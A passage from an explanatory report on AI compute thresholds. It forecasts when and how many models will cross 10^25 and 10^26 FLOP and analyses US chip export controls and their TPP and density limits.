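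Epoch AI's interval for this limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing and nothing else compensated, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters.

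### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The growth factor shows how soon the largest runs will reach a given threshold. If the largest run so far used C and the threshold is T, the time in years is:

log10(T / C) / log10(g)

For a threshold ten times above the largest run, the formula becomes 1 / log10(g) years. The largest run would reach that threshold in 20 months if compute grows 4x a year, 17 months at 5x and 15 months at 6x. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow to 3.6x a year and it would take 22 months.

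Legislation can easily take that long. The EU institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the same month Google announced Gemini Ultra. The rules on systemic risk began to apply 20 months later. By then the largest known training run, Grok 4's, had used ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra's.

GPT-4 is the first known model above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first above 10^26. The table tests the formula by comparing the dates when models first crossed these two main thresholds with projections that start from GPT-3 and grow at a constant rate.

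| | Reaches 10^25 | Reaches 10^26 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | December 2022 | August 2024 | 20 months |
| 5x a year | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| 6x a year | May 2022 | August 2023 | 15 months |
| First known model | March 2023 | February 2025 | 23 months |

Both crossings came later than on any of the three lines, and the 23-month gap between them implies growth of only 3.3x a year. Part of the delay arises because record-breaking models appear months apart, and the next one may exceed a threshold by a wide margin. GPT-4 came three months after the 4x line reached 10^25, but it used more compute than that line gives for March 2023. Grok 4 was also above the 4x line at its release, though it used less than half the compute given by the 5x line. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest estimate rose by about 3.9x a year. Growth since GPT-3 therefore fits the lower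 end of Epoch AI's interval better than the middle.

Epoch AI had done a similar check in 2024, projecting forward from GPT-3 at growth rates of 4x and 5x a year. For GPT-4's release date, the projections were 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for the model was between them, at 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra's, the projections were 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate was again between them, at 5 × 10^25. Forecasting would have been harder in 2020, because the data before GPT-3 showed growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. At those rates, the frontier would reach a threshold set ten times above it in 24 and 14 months, respectively.

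The threshold of 10^26 in the American order of October 2023 was only 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The formula therefore gives it a lifetime of 13 to 14 months if compute grows 4x a year, and just under 12 months at 5x. The first known crossing came nearly 16 months after the order, which President Trump had already rescinded.

### A slowdown or missing data

Since 2025, there has been evidence that growth has changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

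Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers divide training into pre-training, the long run on general data, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI considers that figure rough because the data is limited and the result varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

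In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even as the largest runs kept growing. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", which places it below the American threshold, though future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. Compute growth for leading models therefore slowed in this period, and a trend fitted to the largest runs would have missed the slowdown.

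OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing. Based on press reports of the company's projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also expects that GPT-4.5's final training run cost slightly less than Grok 4's, which cost roughly $500 million. That would be less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Experiments and other development work take up most of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. A company can therefore cut the compute for its final run while using more to develop the model, and little of that additional compute counts toward the thresholds.

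Epoch AI expected the savings from post-training to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would then require a similar increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

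OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra support that prediction. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest to date, using more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and that there are plans to bring 400,000 online. Neither article gives a figure in FLOP.

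In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which was more than a year old. If no one had trained a larger model by then, the record would have grown by only 2.3x a year since Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's statement makes that unlikely, but it does not show that growth has returned to the old trend. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each would together perform 10^20 FLOP per second and pass Grok 4's total after 58 days. But if the record had kept growing by 4x a year after Grok 4, it would have been about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP when Astra appeared. The same chips would need about nine and a half months to reach that total, and about a year to reach the 5x line. A four-month run, for example, would have set a new record but remained well below both lines. OpenAI could have done more in the same time with more chips or a faster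 number format, so this calculation does not show whether its run reached either line.

The flat record since July 2025 is therefore mostly a gap in the data. Several leading developers publish too little for outsiders to count training operations, and Epoch AI does not use its benchmark method on reasoning models, which now include most leading models. Later estimates may fill some of the gap, and Poleg warns that they can change the recent months of his chart. Until then, the 5x figure describes the period since 2020 as a whole and does not measure growth in 2026.

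Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is a partial substitute because it estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, whether or not they disclose anything about individual models. Total capacity limits how large a training run can be, though a developer may devote only a small part of it to any one model. Capacity also affects how long training compute can keep growing at its current rate. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. The largest training runs have grown faster, so they have taken up a growing share of that capacity. Current growth in compute per model is technically feasible until around 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Epoch AI warns that the leading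 developers may hold a much larger share of the world's computing capacity within a few years, after which growth in their capacity would depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips.

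## Forecasting how many models a threshold will catch

A legislator can use the growth rate of the largest training runs to work out when the first model will cross a threshold, but not how many will follow. That number affects a regulator's workload. For each model above the EU threshold, for example, the Commission has to handle a notification and may want to check risk assessments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025), both published in spring 2025, give forecasts for the end of 2026.

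### Why the count accelerates

Each year, a few training runs use nearly as much compute as the largest, and many more use a tenth or a hundredth as much. A fixed threshold may catch only the largest run at first. If this pattern holds while compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold will catch every run within a factor of five of the new largest one after a year, and every run within a factor of 25 after two years.

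Suppose that developers release d models a year in each order of magnitude below the largest run, and that the largest run gains b orders of magnitude a year. When t years have passed since the first crossing, the largest run is b × t orders of magnitude above the threshold. Then:

new models above the threshold per year = d × b × t

total above the threshold = d × b × t² / 2

The yearly number rises in a straight line, and the total rises with the square of the time since the first crossing, so doubling that time quadruples the total.

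This formula comes close to Kumar and Manning's much more detailed forecast. They expect 14 to 16 models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, so d is about 15. Growth of 5x a year makes b about 0.70. Time is measured from March 2023 (GPT-4) for the 10^25 threshold and from February 2025 (Grok 3) for 10^26.

| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Simple formula |
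|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 51 to 119 | 76 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 12 to 38 | 18 |
| 10^25, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 176 |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | 45 to 148 | 79 |

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. A rough forecast for another threshold requires only the growth rate, the date a model first crosses it and the number of models near the frontier.

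The formula is likely to undercount once a threshold is far below the largest training runs, because smaller models are more numerous and more developers can afford them each year. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024. The count quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, whereas growth with the square of the time since 2017 would only have doubled it.

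### Dividing a compute budget

Kumar and Manning work downwards from the compute available for AI to individual models:

1. They project the total compute used for AI in each year up to 2028.
2. They estimate how much of it goes to training, as opposed to other uses such as running finished models.
3. They assign a share of the training compute to the year's largest run, which sets the top of the size range.
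4. They spread training compute over runs of different sizes, following the pattern of past years.
5. They draw individual models from this distribution and count those above each threshold. Repeating the draw with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a median and an interval.

Increasing the largest run's share of compute in the third step can raise or lower the count. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in a year. If the largest run takes 5% of that, it reaches only 5 × 10^25, and no model exceeds 10^26. If it takes 20%, it reaches 2 × 10^26, and the remaining compute is enough for at most seven more models above 10^26. If it takes 50%, the rest is enough for at most four more. The count is highest when the largest run is big enough to exceed the threshold but leaves enough compute for other runs to do the same. The actual count would be lower than these maximums,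 since much of the remaining compute goes to small models.

The forecast number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold grows by more each year. This stability comes largely from the fourth step. If the sizes of other runs relative to the largest follow the same pattern every year, more compute raises the runs and the limit together, and about the same number stay within it. That pattern could still change. Fewer models would be within a factor of ten if one company pulled far ahead of its competitors, and more would be if many companies caught up.

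Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023. The test is weak evidence of how well the method works for the thresholds in current law, because only a handful of models from those years exceed the European threshold and none exceed the American one. It is a better test of how the method distributes smaller runs.

### Starting from the largest run

Epoch AI instead projects the largest run first, then estimates how many models there will be and how far below the largest they will fall. The forecast uses six inputs.

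Three factors determine the size of the largest training run: the cost of the computing cluster, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. Epoch AI starts from a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and a run of 100 days. In the middle of its price range, an Nvidia H100 costs about $36,000 with its share of servers and networking, so $3 billion buys about 83,000. At 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, they complete 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. In the median scenario, spending then grows by about 3x a year, performance per dollar by 1.3x and run length by about 13%. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the 4.6x annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI assumes.

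The other three inputs determine the count. Epoch AI extrapolates the number of notable models released each year. It takes the distribution of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjusts the top so that a chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws the projected number of models from this distribution and counts those above each threshold.

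Three scenarios vary the spending, the number of notable models and the number near the largest run:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
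| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, but disappointing results stop them from spending much more. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a few years. Raising the threshold delays the increase in the number of models caught but doesn't prevent it. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative.

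Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all the training runs in each scenario. The initial scenarios assumed clusters costing $300 billion and $2 trillion, and Epoch AI reduced both because they would have needed an unreasonable amount of power. The revised median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have by then. The revised aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely, so the figure of 528 models is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

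When Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024, it was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. An error of five is tolerable when the forecast is for dozens of models, but not when it is for three or four. The test extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, prices and run length, so it did not check those inputs.

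### What drives the numbers

Epoch AI varied one input at a time to see how much the predicted number of models above 10^26 changed. For the first few years, the number of models near the largest run has a large effect, because 10^26 is near the frontier. By 2030 this input hardly matters, since most models above 10^26 are then far behind the largest run. The total number of notable models and the spread of their sizes have a more lasting effect. Using the spread from either of two unusual years, 2010 or 2017, can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

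Spending affects the count less than these inputs do, and uncertainty about chip efficiency and run length affects it least. By contrast, the date when a threshold is first reached depends almost entirely on growth in the largest training run. Once the largest runs are far above a threshold, the number of models it catches depends mainly on how many organisations train models of moderate size.

The two forecasts nearly agree at first but diverge later. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26, and Epoch AI's is about 30. Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 such models by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. This implies around 150 at the start of 2029, close to the upper end of Kumar and Manning's interval for that date, which is 148.

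One likely reason for Epoch AI's higher totals is that Kumar and Manning divide a limited amount of compute, so every large run leaves less for the others. Epoch AI sets no such limit in its calculation and checks total resources only afterwards. It also assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, which adds models at every size. Near the frontier, however, Epoch AI's count is lower. In its median scenario, the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11% a year to reach 11 in 2030. That implies six or seven in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16. Epoch AI's higher totals therefore come from models below that level of compute.

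Their ranges also mean different things. Kumar and Manning combine their uncertain inputs into a single 90% interval. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 for the start of 2027 comes from three scenarios, to which it assigns no probabilities. It gives an 80% interval within each scenario, but that interval reflects uncertainty only in the three inputs it does not vary between scenarios.

Newer data on chip supply gives some reason to prefer the lower figures for the years after 2026. According to an October 2026 note in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. If supply kept growing at that rate and the largest run grew by 4.6x a year, the largest run's share of new computing power would have to rise about 1.8x a year, or more than elevenfold in four years.

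### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Only 36 models are known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, fewer than Kumar and Manning's interval of 51 to 119. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33, and its table of benchmarked models, as of August 2026, adds three later ones with compute figures: Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25.

The same table shows why 36 is too low. Epoch AI gives no training compute for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, or Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The 2026 models with figures include two Chinese open-weight models below the European threshold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. Because figures are missing mostly for the models most likely to be above the threshold, counting only models with known compute gives too low a total and makes a forecast look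 too high by comparison.

The total can be roughly corrected for missing compute figures. Excluding smaller versions and OpenAI's "Pro" versions, the table contains 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta that were released from August 2025 onwards and have no compute figure. If all of them exceed 10^25 and each counts as a separate model, the total rises from 36 to 53. Adding the 22 older models that Epoch AI could not rule out in mid-2025 brings it to 75. Even without any models released after August 2026, the plausible range of 36 to 75 overlaps the lower half of the forecast interval and almost reaches its median of 77, so the forecast for 10^25 may well be about right.

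The shortfall is larger for the 10^26 threshold. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have estimates above it. The mid-2025 list includes an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, marked as speculative, but the August 2026 table leaves that model's compute blank. GPT-4.5 may also exceed 10^26. The list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI later concluded that it probably used more compute than GPT-5, which Epoch estimates at 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-6 Astra probably exceeds the threshold too, since it is OpenAI's largest run to date.

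Five models would be well below both medians for the end of 2026, and below the 10 that Epoch AI's median scenario projected for the start of that year. To reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, at least seven of the 17 models without figures would have to exceed 10^26. Some of the newest may, but it is doubtful that the earlier ones do, because the shift to post-training kept most leading models below 10^26 until late 2025. Neither forecast had allowed for that shift. The medians for 10^26 therefore look too high, though the missing figures could change this conclusion.

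Six models released in 2025 have estimated training compute above a tenth of that used in the largest run at the time: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. That fits the forecast of six or seven models near the frontier in Epoch AI's median scenario and is far below Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16. But several leading models from that year, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, so the true number is probably between the two forecasts.

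Missing compute estimates would distort comparisons with a forecast less if the share of models without them stayed constant. Epoch AI fitted its forecast to notable models with known compute, which in 2023 were 44 out of 70, so the forecast already includes some undercounting. Disclosure about the largest models has become worse since then, so an analyst who compares a 2026 count with a forecast built on earlier data is partly measuring the decline in disclosure.

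For lower thresholds, basing the forecast on notable models introduces a second bias, which makes the forecast too low. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. A regulator using Epoch AI's projections for a threshold two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier should therefore expect about four times as many models as projected, or more.

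Official records could eventually replace these estimates for the European threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The list would not exactly match a count of models above 10^25, because providers can argue against the classification and the Commission can designate smaller models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months.

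### Models, variants and developers

Both forecasts count models, but a law may count something else, and the total depends heavily on the definition. Between August 2025 and April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5, and Pro versions of four of them. Excluding the smaller "mini" and "nano" models, these account for ten names in Epoch AI's table.

Epoch AI's forecast counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. OpenAI has not published enough to establish how many of the ten product names began with a new run. If all ten came from the same base model, they add one to the count above 10^25. If each numbered version had its own run and the Pro versions did not, they add six, compared with ten if every product name is counted.

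The European Commission's rules would give a result close to Epoch AI's, because they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. Other companies' modifications count only if they are large, so most of the thousands of adapted versions of open models do not add to the number of regulated models.

Release dates can change the number even more. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 consists of 32 that developers had already announced or released and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, that Meta was still training. Counted in different ways, the same list gives these results:

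| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Models estimated above 10^25 | 33 |
| The same, plus models that Epoch AI could not rule out | 55 |
| Developers of the 33 models | 12 |
| Models with an estimate above 10^26 | 2 |
| Models already on the EU market that had to comply at once on 2 August 2025 | 0 |

A forecast of the number of models above 10^25 could be exactly right and still be a poor guide to a regulator's workload in a given year. The list includes models from Chinese developers and one from Saudi Aramco, but a model counts towards the EU's total only if its provider places it on the EU market.

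In California, New York and Illinois, the number of companies matters more than the number of models, because most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A large developer that releases five models above 10^26 needs only one safety framework, although it must publish a transparency report for each new model. No framework is required if five small companies release one such model each. Forecasting the effect of these laws would require predicting which companies will exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, and neither study does this.

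The European AI Office has already contacted more companies than the 12 on the list. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish a summary applies to all general-purpose models, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so these companies are further evidence of how many developers a low threshold can reach.

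## Comparing chip export limits with the growth of computing power

The number of models above a threshold depends partly on how many companies can get enough chips, and US export controls affect that supply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these controls, has limited the performance of individual chips since October 2022. It later added limits on total computing power, such as how much a country could import or a data centre could rent out to Chinese companies. Individual chips improve much more slowly than training compute grows, so a limit on chip performance takes years longer to become outdated than a training threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. A limit on total computing power becomes outdated almost as quickly as a training threshold.

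### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without bit length in the formula, such a chip would look twice as powerful when its maker quoted the 8-bit speed. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is about 2,370, so it takes almost seven H20s to match the rated arithmetic of one H100.

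The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 and H20 both measure about 814 square millimetres, so their densities are 19.4 and 2.9.

Density matters because a chipmaker could avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, and a buyer could link the four together. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so a limit on density would cover it.

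### Chips made to fit the limits

The first rule, from October 2022, controlled chips that met two conditions. The bit length multiplied by trillions of operations per second had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, just met both, with 4,992 and 600. Lighter controls began at 8 trillion operations per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022).

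The main control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing either one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Neither chip lost any of the arithmetic speed that TPP measures, and the H800 had more than three times the performance that the rule treated as sensitive. Slower links make it harder to train one model across many chips, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

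BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register. Baker McKenzie notes that the revision dropped link speed, adopted TPP with clear instructions for calculating it, and added performance density. It also exempted some chips not meant for data centres, including certain gaming chips. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's client alert, says the density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that a second, lower class covered chips that the 2022 rule had not covered but that BIS still considered useful for training advanced military AI.

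| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip falls into a class if it meets the conditions in any of that class's rows. The A800 and H800 had a TPP above 4,800 and became subject to control. The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, matched none of the rows. Its TPP of 2,370 is 1% below the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is about 9% below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia also sold a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card in China with a TPP of about 4,700, just under the 4,800 limit.

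Nvidia cut the quantities that the rules measured and kept or improved the others. The H20 moves data to and from its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so TPP greatly understates how well the H20 does this work. Four products from one company are too few for a statistical test of whether chips cluster below a limit. Still, a TPP of 2,370 against a limit of 2,400, or a link speed cut within weeks of a rule about link speed, is hard to explain except as a response to the rules.

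In April 2025, the government also restricted the H20. It told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, to China. By July it had told Nvidia that it would grant licences.

### Country tiers and caps

Chip limits alone do not restrict how many chips a country can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Framework, tried to do that for most of the world. It divided countries into three tiers:

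| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners of the United States, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | All others, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and Brazil | A default cap of 790 million TPP per country |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

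A presumption of denial means an exporter can apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. The presumption also applied to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the lowest tier, wherever they wanted the chips delivered (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Framework also placed new controls on the weights of some models.

The middle-tier cap comes to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States, and a company that met security standards could apply for its own allocation of up to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the national cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* gives the limit for these orders as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty recipients each buying the maximum could therefore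 have brought in more chips in a year than the cap allowed.

BIS never applied these rules. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the Framework and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Framework remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

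### How large a training run a cap allows

The hardware method for estimating training compute can also convert a chip cap into a training run. Suppose that a country uses its whole default cap on H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and that they reach 40% of that speed in practice:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 / (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

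A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in two months, and one at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in six days. Using as much compute as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have taken about 290 days. The cap would have limited how many such runs a country could do and how far they could exceed 10^26 FLOP.

The 58-day figure is close to a best case. The calculation assumes all the chips work on one model, but the cap applied to a whole country, where cloud companies, universities and startups would have shared them. It also assumes the chips are in one place, or linked well enough to act as one cluster. Finally, it assumes they have all arrived, but the cap covered imports up to the end of 2027.

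| Assumption | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 58 |
| 30% utilisation | 77 |
| 50% utilisation | 46 |
| A quarter of the chips, at 40% | 231 |
| All chips, training with 8-bit numbers at double speed | 29 |

The type of chip makes little difference, because a cap in TPP fixes the total rated arithmetic. Chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, giving each a TPP of about 40,000. The cap would have allowed only about 19,750 of them, but they would have finished the run in roughly the same time. They might have been somewhat faster in practice, since fewer chips need less communication between them. TPP also does not account for memory, so two clusters that use up the same cap can reach different utilisation.

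### The rules in force in late 2026

The next change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), loosened the controls. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered some exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory.

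BIS seems to have set the limits this time to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed new chips to fit the limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, so a company can't design a new chip to take advantage of it. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the specifications.

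The rule also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the default cap that the Framework had set for a middle-tier country. The applicant must also show that the exports will not delay American orders. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

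In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and sets the threshold at 12 million TPP. The requirement also applies when a data centre starts such a service after buying the chips. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

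Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilisation, that hardware would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26, so the limit is far below what a frontier run requires. The 2023 executive order's limit for computing clusters was more than a hundred times higher, at 10^20 operations a second, or 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so splitting a cluster across sites does not avoid the rule. Several unlinked data centres could each stay below the limit, but their customers could not easily combine them to train one model.

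The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw an unacceptable risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Companies with US headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule finally rescinded the Framework, so no national caps apply as of late 2026. Countries still fall into groups with different licensing rules, and the 2023 limits on TPP and density still determine which chips those rules cover.

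### How quickly the limits age

The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips with each limit. A value of 2 means twice the limit, and a value below 1 means the chip is under it. The column for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, uses specifications that Nvidia announced in January 2026.

| Limit | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2025) | Rubin (announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP, October 2022 and 2023 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 29 |
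| 2,400 TPP, October 2023 | 6.6 | 17 | 58 |
| 21,000 TPP, January 2026 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, January 2026 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Rubin's figures look so high partly because of the TPP formula. Nvidia rates the chip at 35 × 10^15 operations a second for training with 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 140,000. The formula counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That ratio suited the H100's generation, whose speed doubled each time the length of the numbers halved. Newer chips speed up by more than that with shorter numbers, so their TPP rises faster than their speed in 16-bit training.

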